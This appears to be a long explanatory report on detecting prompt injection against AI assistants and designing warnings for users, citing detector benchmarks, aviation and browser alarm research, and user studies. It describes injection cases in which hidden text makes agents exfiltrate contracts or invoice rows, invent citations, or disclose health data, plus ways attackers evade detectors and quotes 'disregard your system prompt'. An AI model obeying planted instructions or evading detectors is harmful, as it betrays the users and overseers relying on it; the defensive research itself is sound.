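General-purpose models used as detectors tend to raise too many false alarms. In tests by Chen and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra scored best overall among the models that worked from a prompt alone, but it flagged 14% to 15% of harmless pages. Claude Opus 5.5 flagged only 4% to 5% but missed more attacks. The researchers also trained a small detector on pairs of pages that were identical except for the injection, and it did better than either model.

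*From Detection to Decision* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) reports much worse results on 47,611 inputs that mixed direct attacks, planted instructions and disguised text. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the four detectors tested caught between 0.9% and 12.5% of attacks. Jev, a commercial model trained to give probabilities, performed best.

The table applies Bayes' rule to some of these results, assuming one attack in 1,000 throughout. The catch rates for web pages follow from the reported accuracy, since half the test pages contained an attack.

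| Detector | Tested by | Attacks caught | False alarms | Chance of attack after an alarm | Chance of attack after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | | 90% | 1% | 8.3% | 0.010% |
| Horizon-Labs, AgentDojo | Liu | 82.2% | 1% | 7.6% | 0.018% |
| PIGuard, AgentDojo | Liu | 2.1% | 1% | 0.2% | 0.099% |
| AlignmentCheck on Claude Sonnet 5.5, AgentDojo | Abbasi and colleagues | 88.3% | 3.8% | 2.3% | 0.012% |
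| Detector trained on paired pages, HTML | Chen and colleagues | 98% | 1.35% | 6.8% | 0.002% |
| GPT-6 Astra, HTML pages | Chen and colleagues | 97% | 14.3% | 0.7% | 0.004% |
| Jev, mixed inputs | Lan and colleagues | 12.5% | 1% | 1.2% | 0.088% |

In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) did a similar calculation for two detectors they had trained. Both scored above 0.98 out of 1 on F1, a common measure that combines missed attacks and false alarms. With 999 safe inputs for every injection, only 7.0% of one detector's alarms and 3.8% of the other's would be real.

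Jailbreak detectors have reached far lower alarm rates in one narrow field. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's defence against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A lightweight classifier screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to one that uses more compute, so a false alarm at the first stage takes some computing time but does not block the user. In a trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of exchanges, compared with 0.38% for the version published in 2025. Some of those flags may have been real attempts, so the false-alarm rate is probably even lower.

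Human testers spent over 1,700 hours attacking the system. None found a jailbreak that drew answers to all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. This is good evidence that the system resists jailbreaks, but it doesn't provide a catch rate for Bayes' rule. If a mail detector had a false-alarm rate of 0.05% and still caught 90% of attacks, one alarm would mean a 64% chance of an attack, as high as the chance after two alarms in the example.

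### Attackers who adapt

The catch rates in the table come from fixed collections of attacks, but a real attacker can try different wordings until the detector stays silent. Suppose this reduces the catch rate in the example from 90% to 30%, with the same number of false alarms. An alarm then means about a 2.9% chance of attack, and stopping is worthwhile only if the harm exceeds about 33 times the cost. The detector now misses 70 attacks in 100,000 tasks instead of ten, so the chance of an attack when there is no alarm rises about sevenfold, to 0.07%. The employee should therefore give less weight to both alarms and silence.

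She would have trouble noticing the change. Most alarms were already false, so their total falls only from 1,089 to 1,029 per 100,000 tasks.

Published tests have found drops to well below 30%. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) set three released detectors to a 1% false-alarm rate on ordinary prompts, then tried other kinds of attack without changing the setting. The detectors missed between 1% and 97% of attacks, depending on the kind. When Biswas used a program to rewrite the attacks as innocuous prose, the miss rate came close to 100%, even though the program had no access to the detectors' internals. Abbasi and colleagues found that adding 1,200 characters of padding to the planted text cut one detector's catch rate from 77% to 3%, but they didn't test whether the padded attacks would still have worked on an agent. If a detector flags attacks no more often than safe tasks, neither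 its alarms nor its silence should change anyone's mind.

An attacker can also set off false alarms on purpose, and quoting suspicious phrases may be enough to do it. A simple detector that Shire and Kim trained gave a 72% probability of injection to a question about why "disregard your system prompt" is a risky phrase. Suppose an attacker floods the company with such harmless messages, raising the share of safe tasks that trigger an alarm from 1% to 6%. The chance that an alarm marks a real attack then falls from 8.3% to about 1.5%. The attacker may hope that staff stop checking alarms, or that the operator makes the detector less sensitive, and then send the real attack. Axelsson cites advice from 1948 that burglars should tackle an alarm system during normal working hours, when guards are used to false alarms.

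But the flood of false alarms would raise total alarms more than fivefold, to about 6,100 per 100,000 tasks, which an operator watching the totals could hardly miss. Although each alarm would deserve less weight, the surge would suggest that somebody is preparing an attack, so the operator should raise its estimate of the base rate of compromise. How well this tactic works against AI detectors is unknown. Biswas, Liu, and Abbasi and colleagues tested evasion or fixed attacks, not deliberate false alarms.

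### Alarms that state a likelihood

Most detectors compute a score and sound an alarm when it passes a threshold, so a borderline message and a blatant attack look the same to the employee. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz (1988) studied likelihood alarm displays, which show how probable the dangerous condition is. Participants performed a tracking task while judging whether four numbers came from a "signal" or a "no-signal" condition, and an automated monitor indicated how likely a signal was. Such monitoring could improve performance on both tasks, and the graded displays could help people divide their attention without necessarily adding to their load. The experiment used simulated readings and no attacker, so it supports using graded alarms to manage attention but does not show that people would judge attacks on AI correctly.

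Grading alarms could reduce the total harm from attacks and needless stops. Suppose the example's 1,089 alarms divide into 100 marked "likely", of which 60 are real, and 989 marked "possible", of which 30 are real. The chance of attack is then 60% for a "likely" alarm and 3% for a "possible" one. If an attack does 20 times as much harm as a needless stop, the employee should stop for "likely" and carry on for "possible". With only one kind of alarm, she should stop every time, and 999 of those stops would be needless. Grading reduces the needless stops to 40 but lets 30 more attacks through, and the total harm still falls by about a third.

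She could also pass doubtful cases to a reviewer. Lan and colleagues use illustrative penalties of 1 for blocking a safe input, 100 for letting an attack through and 0.5 for a review. With these penalties and a reviewer who never errs, she should allow inputs with less than a 0.5% chance of being an attack, block those above 50% and send the rest to the reviewer. An alarm with an 8.3% chance of being a real attack would go to review.

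Their actual reviewer, a language model set to miss as few attacks as possible, wrongly rejected 98.6% of safe inputs in the data used to set it up. To keep missed attacks to 1%, the combined systems had to send more than 91.8% of inputs to this reviewer, and they still blocked over 40% of the safe ones.

A stated likelihood also has to be accurate, and current scores often aren't. In Biswas's tests, the detectors rated the attacks they missed as, on average, at least 99% likely to be safe. Jev missed 64.9% of attacks at its default threshold and rated those as, on average, only 16% likely to be attacks.

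Even a score that was accurate in testing can mislead if attacks are rarer in actual use. If half the test inputs were attacks, a correct score of 90% means that the evidence multiplies the odds of an attack by nine. In an inbox with one attack per 1,000 tasks, the same evidence raises the chance of an attack to only 0.9%. Before showing users a percentage, an operator should adjust the score for how often attacks occur in its own system and compare the result with what investigations of past alarms found.

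### Which parts to stop trusting

An alarm about the mail assistant should lower trust in some of its parts more than others. Evidence should lower trust in a component only if that evidence is more likely when the component is compromised than when it is sound. Hidden instructions in an invoice are strong evidence against the invoice but no evidence that someone has altered the model's weights, because the invoice would have arrived either way.

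A confirmed injection doesn't prove that the assistant obeyed it, either. In tests by Chen and colleagues, injections copied unchanged from real pages succeeded against seven agents in 0.5% to 4% of tasks. When the researchers revised the injections in response to each agent's behaviour, for up to 64 attempts, the success rate rose to between 31% and 95%. Mascellino reports that in Zscaler's tests, 4 of the 26 models followed instructions on a fake documentation page to pay for a licence key. So after a confirmed injection, the employee should distrust the email completely and check the server's records to see what the assistant did next.

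If the assistant did obey the email, everything that followed from it is suspect, including the assistant's summary, its replies, any settings it changed, any notes it saved to memory and later work that drew on those notes. Work it finished before opening the email is no less reliable. If it read the email at 9:00 and the alarm sounded at 11:00, the two hours of work in between need checking. The assistant's permissions also limit what is suspect. If it could read the calendar but not change it, the appointments are still correct, though the attacker may now know them.

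If a model's weights have been altered, everything it has produced since is suspect, including its reports about itself and work that involved no suspicious message. Other assistants running from the same file are equally suspect. If the file failed its signature check today and last passed on Monday, everything since Monday is in doubt. If the model was poisoned during training, it was never sound. Records the model could not change, such as the mail server's log, are still usable.

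Sometimes the fault lies outside the model. *AI agent security* (Constantin, July 2026) describes an attack that Manifold Security demonstrated on Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant. The assistant starts certain built-in tasks when the user clicks, but it did not check whether the click was genuine. Another browser extension could forge a click with six lines of code and make the assistant read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar. The attack did not alter the model or require a hostile email. A victim should distrust every task that a click started after the rogue extension was installed, and assume that the extension's makers have seen her email. Replacing the model would not help, because the fault is in how the assistant accepts clicks.

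The employee may not know at first which component failed. If contracts have left the company and a poisoned email explains why, she can limit her distrust to what followed from that email. If nobody can find such a message, altered settings, tools or weights become more likely, and she should distrust all the assistant's work until someone rules them out.

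## How warnings are designed in cockpits, control rooms and browsers

The employee can limit her distrust to the right parts of the assistant only if the warning gives her enough information. AI products have few established rules for such warnings. Aviation and the process industries have detailed rules for their alarms, and browser makers have measured how millions of people respond to browser warnings.

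### Cockpit alerts

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates how airliners alert their crews. The binding rule, FAA's *14 CFR 25.1322 amendment 131* (2022), requires each alert to give the crew the information they need to identify the problem and decide what, if anything, to do about it. An advisory circular, FAA's *Flightcrew Alerting* (2010), describes one acceptable way for manufacturers to comply. Alerts fall into three levels, depending on how soon the crew must know and act. The last column of the table lists suggested equivalents for the mail assistant.

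| Level | Crew must know | Crew must act | Colour | Mail assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | At once | At once | Red | It is sending contracts to an unknown address |
| Caution | At once | Soon | Amber or yellow | It has read an email with hidden instructions but has not acted since |
| Advisory | When they next scan the display | Possibly, later | A different colour, never green | A filter removed hidden text before the assistant read the email |

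The FAA rules out green for alerts because crews take it to mean that all is normal. It also restricts the use of red and amber for other purposes, so that crews don't become desensitised to them. Warnings and cautions must reach the crew through at least two senses, usually sight and hearing, so that a pilot who is looking out of the window still notices them. A few dangers, such as flying towards the ground, leave no time for the crew to hear a general alarm and then read a message, so each has its own voice command, such as "Pull up".

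Under the circular, designers should also inhibit an alert if it could create a hazard by distracting the crew, if it gives them information they don't need, or if one higher-level alert can replace several. When an engine shuts down, for example, its generator, hydraulic pump and air supply stop too, so one "engine shutdown" message can replace the separate messages. If the crew inhibit an alert by hand, the cockpit must display an unmistakable indication that the alert is inhibited for as long as the inhibit lasts.

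A hijacked mail assistant could likewise set off a text classifier, a monitor of its tool use and an alarm on the mail server within a minute. One message would serve the employee better than three. The operator should still keep the three records separate as evidence, and should not let the assistant suppress alerts. The FAA circular covers failures, not attackers, but it recommends that manufacturers look for any single failure that could disable both a system and its alert.

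The FAA distinguishes false alerts, which come from a failure in the alerting system, from nuisance alerts, which are inappropriate in the circumstances even though the system is working as designed. A detector that flags a security newsletter for quoting attack phrases is producing a nuisance alert. To prevent such alerts, its designers would have to change what it looks for, since there is no fault to repair.

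### Alarm limits in control rooms

A cockpit can produce too many alerts even if every alert follows the rules, according to guidance compiled by the US Department of Transportation (2013). The standard industrial example is the explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, in July 1994, which injured 26 people. Staff faced a barrage of alarms for five hours beforehand, according to *Why is alarm management an issue?*, an advice page from Britain's Health and Safety Executive. In the last ten minutes, two operators had to deal with 275 alarms. The IChemE Safety Centre, part of the Institution of Chemical Engineers, explains that alarms came so fast that operators cancelled them as a nuisance without necessarily recognising what they meant.

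HSE advises that every alarm should have a defined response and should sound early enough for the operator to carry it out before the situation gets worse. Under the international standard IEC 62682, an alarm by definition signals a condition "requiring a timely response" (quoted in IChemE, 2021). Conditions that need no response belong in a log or a report. If the mail assistant's filter blocked fourteen injection attempts overnight and the employee has nothing to do about them, she does not need an alarm. Giving the operator enough time is harder. An alarm that sounds after the contracts have been sent is too late to stop the transfer, so the system has to check a message before sending it.

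The main American standard, ISA-18.2, dates from 2009. ISA, the International Society of Automation, revised it in 2016. The best-known guidance is EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024), usually called EEMUA 191, from an association of companies that use industrial equipment. The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) brings together the numerical targets from these documents:

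- An operator should get about one alarm every ten minutes on average, because that is roughly how long it takes to assess a problem, correct it and see the plant respond.
- More than ten alarms in ten minutes is a flood, which lasts until the rate drops below five. A plant should spend less than 1% of its time in flood.
- About 80% of alarms should have low priority, 15% medium and 5% high. If more have high priority, either the plant is grossly unsafe or someone has assigned the priorities wrongly.
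- Fewer than five alarms should be stale, meaning that they have stayed on for a long period such as 24 hours. The EEMUA target is slightly looser, at fewer than ten.

To meet these targets, a team goes through the possible alarms one by one and records why each should exist, a process called rationalisation. On an existing plant, the team can start with the few alarms that go off most often. The Safety Centre recommends measuring the peak alarm rate as well as the average, because operators hardly need alarms when the plant is stable, and most alarm systems fail during an upset, when they would be most useful.

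The detector in the earlier example would do badly on these measures. If a company's assistants perform 100,000 tasks a day, the detector raises 1,089 alarms. A reviewer who handles one every ten minutes can get through 48 in an eight-hour shift, so the company would need about 23 shifts a day. The Safety Centre derived its targets from large plants with central control rooms and advises other industries to adjust them. A reviewer might need only two minutes to dismiss a suspicious newsletter, for example. The calculation is still worth doing before anyone switches the detector on. The target for stale alarms is also a reason not to use a permanent banner saying that the assistant may follow hidden instructions, since the banner is always true and never gives the employee anything to do.

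### What browser users do

Browser users are a closer match for people who use AI assistants than pilots and plant operators, who train for their alarms. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) studied three kinds of full-page browser warning that users could override. Malware and phishing warnings appear when a site is on Google's list of dangerous sites, and nearly all of them are correct. Certificate warnings appear when the browser can't verify that it has a private connection to the real site. Someone may be intercepting the connection, but often the site's owner has set up the server wrongly.

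Chrome and Firefox collect usage statistics from people who agree to share them. Akhawe and Felt used these statistics to record 25.4 million warnings in May and June 2013 and count how often people clicked through the warning to the site.

| Warning | Clicked through in Firefox | Clicked through in Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

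Every rate except the 70.2% for Chrome's certificate warning was much better than security specialists expected. In earlier laboratory studies, most participants had ignored certificate warnings, but in one study 46% said they clicked through because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to finish the task. Akhawe and Felt could not tell which certificate warnings were false alarms, so the 70.2% includes people who were right to continue.

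The number of clicks probably doesn't explain the gap between the browsers. Firefox required three clicks to get past a certificate warning and Chrome one. For malware warnings, Chrome required two clicks and Firefox one, but Chrome users still clicked through more often. Chrome also blocked some important sites outright, which removed them from the count and could account for up to 15 of the 37 percentage points. When Google later showed Chrome users a version of the Firefox warning, the share who turned back rose to 44%, so the design accounts for part of the gap.

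Chrome users responded to certificate warnings quickly. Of those who clicked through, 47% did so within 1.5 seconds, and of those who left, 47% did so within 3.5 seconds. They clicked "Help me understand" on only 1.6% of these warnings, and nobody in the Firefox sample opened "Technical Details". Information in the main text seems to have had more effect. Chrome stated the specific fault there, and click-through ranged from 57.4% for an expired certificate to 81.8% for one from an untrusted issuer. Firefox put the fault in a later dialog box, where it made little difference.

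Google then redesigned the Chrome certificate warning. In *Improving SSL Warnings*, Felt, Ainslie and colleagues (2015) wanted people to understand the threat or, failing that, to turn back. They cut the jargon and lowered the reading level from eleventh grade to between sixth and seventh grade. The new title was "Your connection is not private", and one sentence listed what attackers might steal. A bright blue button led back to safety, and the link to continue appeared only after the user clicked "Advanced".

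The team tested the changes separately on users of pre-release Chrome, with over 4,000 warnings for each version. With the old warning, 30.9% turned back. The new text raised this only to 32.1% in the old layout, but to 58.3% in the new one. Adding a yellow background, which the team had expected to help, lowered it to 53.3%. After release, the share of ordinary users who turned back rose from 37% to 62%, and it was still 61% several months later, so the effect did not depend on novelty.

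The new text barely improved understanding. The team collected 7,537 answers to short surveys. When people were asked what could happen if they ignored the error while checking email, 49.2% of those who saw the new text chose the correct answer, compared with 37.7% of those who saw the old text. The question had only two possible answers, so guessing would have been right half the time. When the warning concerned a bank's website, only 18% identified bank statements as the data at risk, whichever text they saw. Most people thought everything was at risk, including documents on their own computer.

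So the new layout got people to turn back without getting them to understand why. That works in a browser, where leaving the page is the safe choice whatever the cause. A prominent button might get the employee with a hijacked assistant to pause it, but she also has to find out what it sent and which of its work to distrust, which requires understanding the warning.

### Why people override warnings

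Some people override a warning because they misunderstand the threat. Felt and colleagues describe earlier interviews and surveys in which people thought certificate warnings were about viruses, and one person felt safe because "I use a Mac". Six interviewees said they could ignore such warnings on bank websites because banks have good security. In fact, a bank with good security is unlikely to have set up its server wrongly, so a warning there is more likely to indicate a real attack.

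Users' trust in a site also affects how they respond to warnings about it. Almuhimedi, Felt and colleagues, in *Your Reputation Precedes You* (2014), examined Chrome's malware warnings, which users ignored about a fifth of the time. Users consistently heeded warnings about sites they had not visited before, but were less predictable with sites they knew. Malkin and Egelman (2018), in *An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings*, asked more than 6,000 Chrome and Firefox users why they had just obeyed or overridden a real warning. They found a range of smaller misunderstandings that varied with the situation, rather than one dominant failure in the warnings.

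The employee could easily make the same mistake about an invoice from a supplier she has paid for years. A warning that calls the email dangerous conflicts with what she knows about the sender, but a warning that mentions hidden text in it gives her a reason to worry even if she trusts the supplier, whose account may have been hijacked.

### What a warning should contain

These rules and findings suggest that a warning about a compromised AI system should state what is suspected, how sure the system is, what is affected, what to do now and how to check.

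FAA guidance gives cockpit messages a fixed format that covers what is suspected and what is affected. A message has a general heading such as "FUEL", then the specific subsystem or location, then the condition, such as "LOW". Without the location, the crew could respond to the wrong part, for example by treating a fire in one engine as a fire in the other. Felt and colleagues similarly wanted users to know where the threat came from and which data it put at risk. Someone who thinks a certificate warning is about the website will judge the website, even though the attacker is on the network. Similarly, an employee who thinks her compromised AI assistant is only making mistakes may correct its summary and leave it running.

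A warning needs to show the system's certainty separately from the urgency of the problem. Chrome's download warnings show certainty. 9to5Google (2024) describes a grey triangle for "suspicious" files, where Google has lower confidence and the risk is unknown, and a red stop sign for "dangerous" files, where confidence and risk are both high. Google (2024) reports that people bypassed fewer warnings and heeded them faster after the change. It gives no figures, and it rewrote the messages at the same time, so the two tiers may not explain all of the improvement. Cockpit alert levels, by contrast, show urgency. A mail assistant needs to show both. An 8% chance that a large payment is going to a thief is urgent despite the uncertainty. Hidden text in a junk email that the assistant never opened can wait, even if it is certainly an attack. If the assistant used red only for near-certain attacks,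 the payment problem would look minor.

The instruction should name an action, and the layout should make the safe choice easy. The FAA advises against starting a voice message with "don't", because a pilot who misses that word will hear the opposite instruction. Someone skimming a screen could make the same mistake, so "Keep the assistant paused" is better than "Don't restart the assistant".

The last item is a way to check the warning. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) presents a screen designed for people who must approve an AI agent's actions. In its example, a user lets an agent send an auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a vendor's note make the agent copy the raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks permission to send it. The recipient is approved and the file name looks normal, so an ordinary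 approval prompt gives the user no reason to refuse.

The new screen quotes the user's original restriction and shows the exact file, the recipient, and the consequence, which is that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows. It links that consequence to the recorded events behind it and marks any gaps in the record. A separate monitor supplies the record without relying on the agent's account. In a small study, people approved fewer unsafe actions with this screen than with an ordinary prompt.

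### Two messages for the mail assistant

A poor warning about the hijacked assistant might read:

> **Security alert PI-1042**
>
> Anomalous instruction-following detected in context. Injection score: 0.90. Proceeding may be unsafe.
>
> [Continue] [Cancel] [Learn more]

The employee can't tell which email caused the alert or what the assistant did. She will probably read the score as a 90% chance of attack, although the real chance may be far lower when attacks are rare. "Continue" and "Cancel" look equally sensible, and she can't tell whether "Cancel" stops the assistant or dismisses the alert. Any useful information is behind "Learn more", which few people will click.

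A better one might read:

> **Mail assistant paused: an email may have hijacked it**
>
> An invoice from Hartwell Supplies, opened at 9:00, contains hidden instructions. The assistant then tried to send 14 contracts to an address your company has never used. About two in three alerts like this are real attacks.
>
> **Affected:** The mail server is holding the 14 contracts. Anything the assistant wrote or sent after 9:00 may be unreliable.
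>
> **Do now:** Keep the assistant paused and call the IT security desk on the number on your staff card.
>
> **To check:** Open the mail server's log from the company portal and look at what went out after 9:00.
>
> [Keep paused] Advanced

The headline and the button are enough for someone who reads the message for only two seconds, because the assistant is already paused. "Two in three" is the 64% from the earlier example with two alarms. The message should appear in the platform's strip outside the conversation. It contains no link or phone number because an attacker could still imitate it.

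It is also about eighty words longer than the poor one, which is a disadvantage. Felt and colleagues found that advice on warnings conflicts, because a text cannot easily be brief and simple while also being specific and complete. They chose brevity, and people turned back without understanding the warning. The longer message depends on employees taking the time to read it once their assistant has stopped, and nobody has tested whether they do.

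### Where the rules carry over poorly

A cockpit message can be three words long because the pilot has trained for it and has a checklist to follow. Some aircraft display the right checklist automatically. Most people who use an AI assistant have no training in prompt injection and no checklist, so short messages and colours copied from the cockpit would lack much of what makes them work there. For example, an amber light would tell users little if they had never learned the difference between a caution and a warning.

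The untrained people in browser studies usually obeyed malware warnings, but those warnings were almost always right. When attacks are rare, most alarms from today's injection detectors are false. People may therefore treat these alarms more like certificate warnings, which Chrome users overrode 70% of the time before the redesign. The comparison is rough, since Firefox users overrode certificate warnings only a third of the time, but an operator should not expect an override rate as low as the 7% for Firefox's malware warnings.

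A company can make up part of the difference by sending the plain message to the employee and the technical alert to its security staff, who can train for it and follow a checklist. A freelancer who uses the same assistant at home has no security staff, so the message to her has to include the checklist, starting with how to see what the assistant sent and how to cut off its access to her mail.

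## What warnings do for people who use AI agents

Nobody has tested the mail assistant's longer message on employees, but several experiments have tested simpler warnings on people whose AI system was working against them. In the main experiment, published in February 2026, Li and colleagues compared three ways of warning people that an agent might be compromised. A smaller study shows what people do without a warning.

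### Following advice they distrust

In *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do*, Lit, Crowder and colleagues (2025) asked 15 people to set up a Windows computer for working from home, with a chatbot as their only source of advice. None was a security professional, and all thought they were testing a new product. For the first three tasks, the chatbot ran on a sound model. For the last two, it ran on a model the researchers had trained to give plausible but harmful advice, such as choosing a password of three or four characters, running several antivirus programs at once or turning off the screen lock.

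Eight people followed all the bad advice and four followed some of it. The researchers count 16 of the 30 affected tasks as completed on bad advice, apparently leaving out tasks people thought they had not finished. Nobody reported suspecting deception.

People did trust the altered chatbot less. The researchers classified them as trusting the sound chatbot in 34 of 42 rated tasks and the altered one in 11 of 28. But lower trust often didn't change what people did. One participant said they would not trust a chatbot to help an average person secure a computer, yet opened two firewall ports on its advice. Another had little confidence in the firewall instructions but, with no experience of their own to go on, followed them anyway.

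The altered chatbot could still guide people to the right Windows menu, and its accurate directions seem to have helped sustain their trust despite its bad advice. One participant rejected its advice to turn off the screen lock but rated it more trustworthy than on the previous task, apparently because it had described the settings correctly. Another participant's trust fell sharply for a reason unrelated to the bad advice: they tried to follow its firewall directions in the wrong program, and the directions didn't match the screen. Both participants were judging the chatbot's ability, which the attack had left mostly intact.

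The setting encouraged compliance, because participants had written instructions to act on the chatbot's advice and no internet access to check it. Fifteen people are also too few to show how common this behaviour is.

### Three warnings for hijacked agents

Li and colleagues built HAT-Lab (Human-Agent Trust Laboratory), a platform on which people carry out tasks with working agents. They recruited 303 people online, most of whom were under 35, had a degree and used AI regularly. Each person did three of nine tasks, and the agent misbehaved in every task.

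In one task, hidden text in a job advertisement made the agent spell "University" as "Universität" in a cover letter. In another, a tampered questionnaire made a medical agent report a dangerously high depression score for a patient who was not severely depressed. A search agent read a page with instructions to switch off its search tool and invent citations. A secretary agent arranged a health appointment and then a flight, and disclosed the user's recent heart surgery to the airline. That last case was closer to a fault than an attack, since the agent failed to keep the two tasks separate.

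Every participant received one of three warnings. The paper counts participants as noticing a risk if they answered "yes" or "unsure" when asked whether anything in the agent's output seemed unusual or questionable.

| Warning | How it worked | People, in the methods | People, in the results | Risk noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-time notice | A general disclaimer at the start | 101 | 183 | 8.6% |
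| Persistent reminder | A small icon and warning with every reply | 103 | 60 | 20.0% |
| Interrupting alert | A dialog that appeared on suspicious output and stopped work until the person acknowledged it | 99 | 60 | 25.0% |

Correctly describing the attack was harder. People did so in 2.7% of cases with the one-time notice and 17.2% with the alert, a dialog that stopped their work. Only 24% of people noticed the one-time notice, so detection rates in the group shown it are probably roughly what they would be without any warning.

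The two sets of group sizes in the table conflict. The methods section describes random assignment to groups of similar size, but the results tables list 183, 60 and 60 people. An appendix explains why the researchers removed 26 of the original 329 participants, but not why the group sizes changed. The published percentages exactly match the uneven groups if people did three tasks each and noticed something in 47 of 549 tasks with the notice, 36 of 180 with the reminder and 45 of 180 with the alert.

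On those numbers, the one-time notice did clearly worse than the other two, but the nine-task gap between the reminder and the alert could easily be chance. The 82 extra people in the notice group are a larger worry. If they were not randomly assigned, they may have differed from the others before they saw any warning.

The alert helped much more on some tasks than on others. Compared with the one-time notice, it raised the share of people who noticed a risk from 6.3% to 40% for the cover letter and from 9.8% to 50% for the web search, but only from 7.9% to 15% for the travel booking and from 9.3% to 15% for the mail agent. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the effort of checking. An odd word in a letter is easy to spot, but a person would have to look up a competitor's fare elsewhere to discover that the travel agent had added $10 to it.

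That explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not vary how much effort checking took within a task, and the attacks also differed in how much evidence they left. The mail agent deleted the evidence, so a person who stopped to check might have found nothing. The figures for single tasks also come from small samples. About 20 of the 60 people in the alert group did each task, so 15% is three people. Even so, the mail result is discouraging for the employee with the hijacked assistant. An alert would have to point her to an independent channel, such as the mail server's log.

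Technical expertise did not appear to help people notice risks. IT and technical professionals noticed a risk in 6.8% of tasks with the notice, compared with 9.6% for everyone else. The figures were 18.4% and 21.5% with the reminder, and 22.2% and 26.5% with the alert. When an agent recommended a malicious software package, none of the professionals noticed anything, compared with 8.1% of other users. Li and colleagues suggest that experts look closely at what an agent produces but trust how it works without checking. One participant described trusting the AI's logic and checking only for simple syntax errors. The evidence that experts do worse is weak, because the gap is only three or four percentage points in each group and could be chance.

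### Better detection or more suspicion

A warning can lead people to report more attacks by helping them tell a hijacked agent from an uncompromised one, or by making them suspicious of every agent. HAT-Lab cannot fully separate these effects because none of its nine tasks used an agent that behaved properly. The alert roughly tripled the share of tasks in which people noticed a risk. If it would also have tripled the share of people who suspected an uncompromised agent, their suspicion would be no better evidence of an attack than it was without the alert.

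Asking people to describe the attack gives some protection against this. People who noticed a risk could correctly describe the attack about a third of the time with the one-time notice and about two-thirds of the time with the alert. General suspicion would not produce that improvement, although the alert's wording might have given some people the answer.

In the sample questionnaire in the paper's appendix, participants answered the question about anything unusual, then read that one of the cover letters had contained manipulated content and rated how severe the problem was. If the other questionnaires followed the same pattern, participants answered their second and third knowing that at least one agent had misled them. This would make detection look better than it was in all three groups.

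It also weakens the paper's claim that people know which tasks are risky but don't act more safely. Participants rated the medical attack the most severe, at 4.33 out of 5, and noticed it in only 7.3% of cases. But they apparently gave the rating after learning about the attack, so the rating is weak evidence of what they knew while working.

Hossain and colleagues included both malicious and legitimate requests in their experiment, which makes it a better test of whether people can tell them apart. They compared their approval screen, which states the consequence of an agent's action, with three simpler screens. Eighty unpaid volunteers each used one of the four screens to judge six malicious and six legitimate requests, for a total of 960 decisions.

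| What the screen showed | Malicious requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original restriction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

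People who were shown more about a request were more cautious, but they were also better at telling malicious requests from legitimate ones. Those who saw the consequence screen refused 37 more of the 120 malicious requests than those who saw the short description, and only seven more of the 120 legitimate ones. They also answered 81.7% of the questions about the requests correctly, compared with 57.1% for those who saw the short description.

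Most of this gain came from showing people the facts at all. The log contained the same information as the consequence screen, so comparing the two tests whether the new layout helped. The consequence screen reduced unsafe approvals by an estimated 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95% credible interval (the range that probably contains the true effect) ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so the layout may have made no difference. When a violation depended on several linked steps, people approved 7 of 30 malicious requests with either screen.

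Half the requests in this study were malicious. When attacks are rarer, extra caution makes people refuse many more legitimate requests for each attack they stop. If 100 requests in 100,000 were malicious and people behaved as they did in the experiment, the consequence screen would lead them to stop about 31 more attacks and refuse about 5,800 more legitimate requests than the short description would. People who approve harmless requests all day would probably become less careful, which would reduce both figures.

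### Warnings that raise trust

HAT-Lab's most important result for trust calibration is that people who missed the attack despite seeing the reminder or the alert often said afterwards that their trust in AI had grown. They reported a larger increase than people who had seen only the one-time notice. They took the warnings as a sign of a careful system. One IT professional said that the security alert "improved my overall sense of safety", and another participant thought the platform had thoughtful safeguards.

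A warning should not make people trust an AI agent more. A reminder that accompanies every reply appears whether or not the agent has been hijacked, so it should leave trust unchanged. An alert about suspicious output should lower trust. Suppose a hijacked mail assistant shows a small shield and the words "Check for hidden instructions" beside each summary. An employee reads a summary, finds nothing odd and trusts it more because she takes the shield to mean that someone is looking after her security.

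Satisfaction followed the same pattern. People who missed the attack rated how pleasant the experience was at an average of 4.12 out of 5 with the notice, 4.30 with the reminder and 4.59 with the alert. People who noticed the attack under the alert gave an average of 3.96. Li and colleagues conclude that users welcome a useful interruption, but the highest ratings came from people who got the alert and still missed the attack. An operator who chose a warning based on a satisfaction survey could easily be misled.

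The size of the effect on trust is uncertain, partly because the survey asked people how their trust in AI systems had changed, not how much they trusted the agent they had just used. The people who missed the attack also differ between groups. Participants who noticed an attack started the study with somewhat lower trust in AI. If the alert mainly helped less trusting people, those who still missed the attack were probably more trusting from the start.

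A much more specific warning had the opposite effect in the experiment reported in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026). In it, 488 people sought advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim, such as steering someone who asked about managing money towards high-risk decisions. The researchers had put this aim in the chatbot's instructions, so it hadn't been hijacked, but it resembled a hijacked assistant in what the user experienced.

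Half the participants used an ordinary chat window. The others used DISARM, an interface that interrupted them after the third reply with a warning that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a small tag marked each reply that used a manipulative tactic and gave the type of pressure, such as emotional or social. Clicking on the reply highlighted the manipulative phrase and showed the tactic's name, how it might influence the reader and what hidden aim it might serve.

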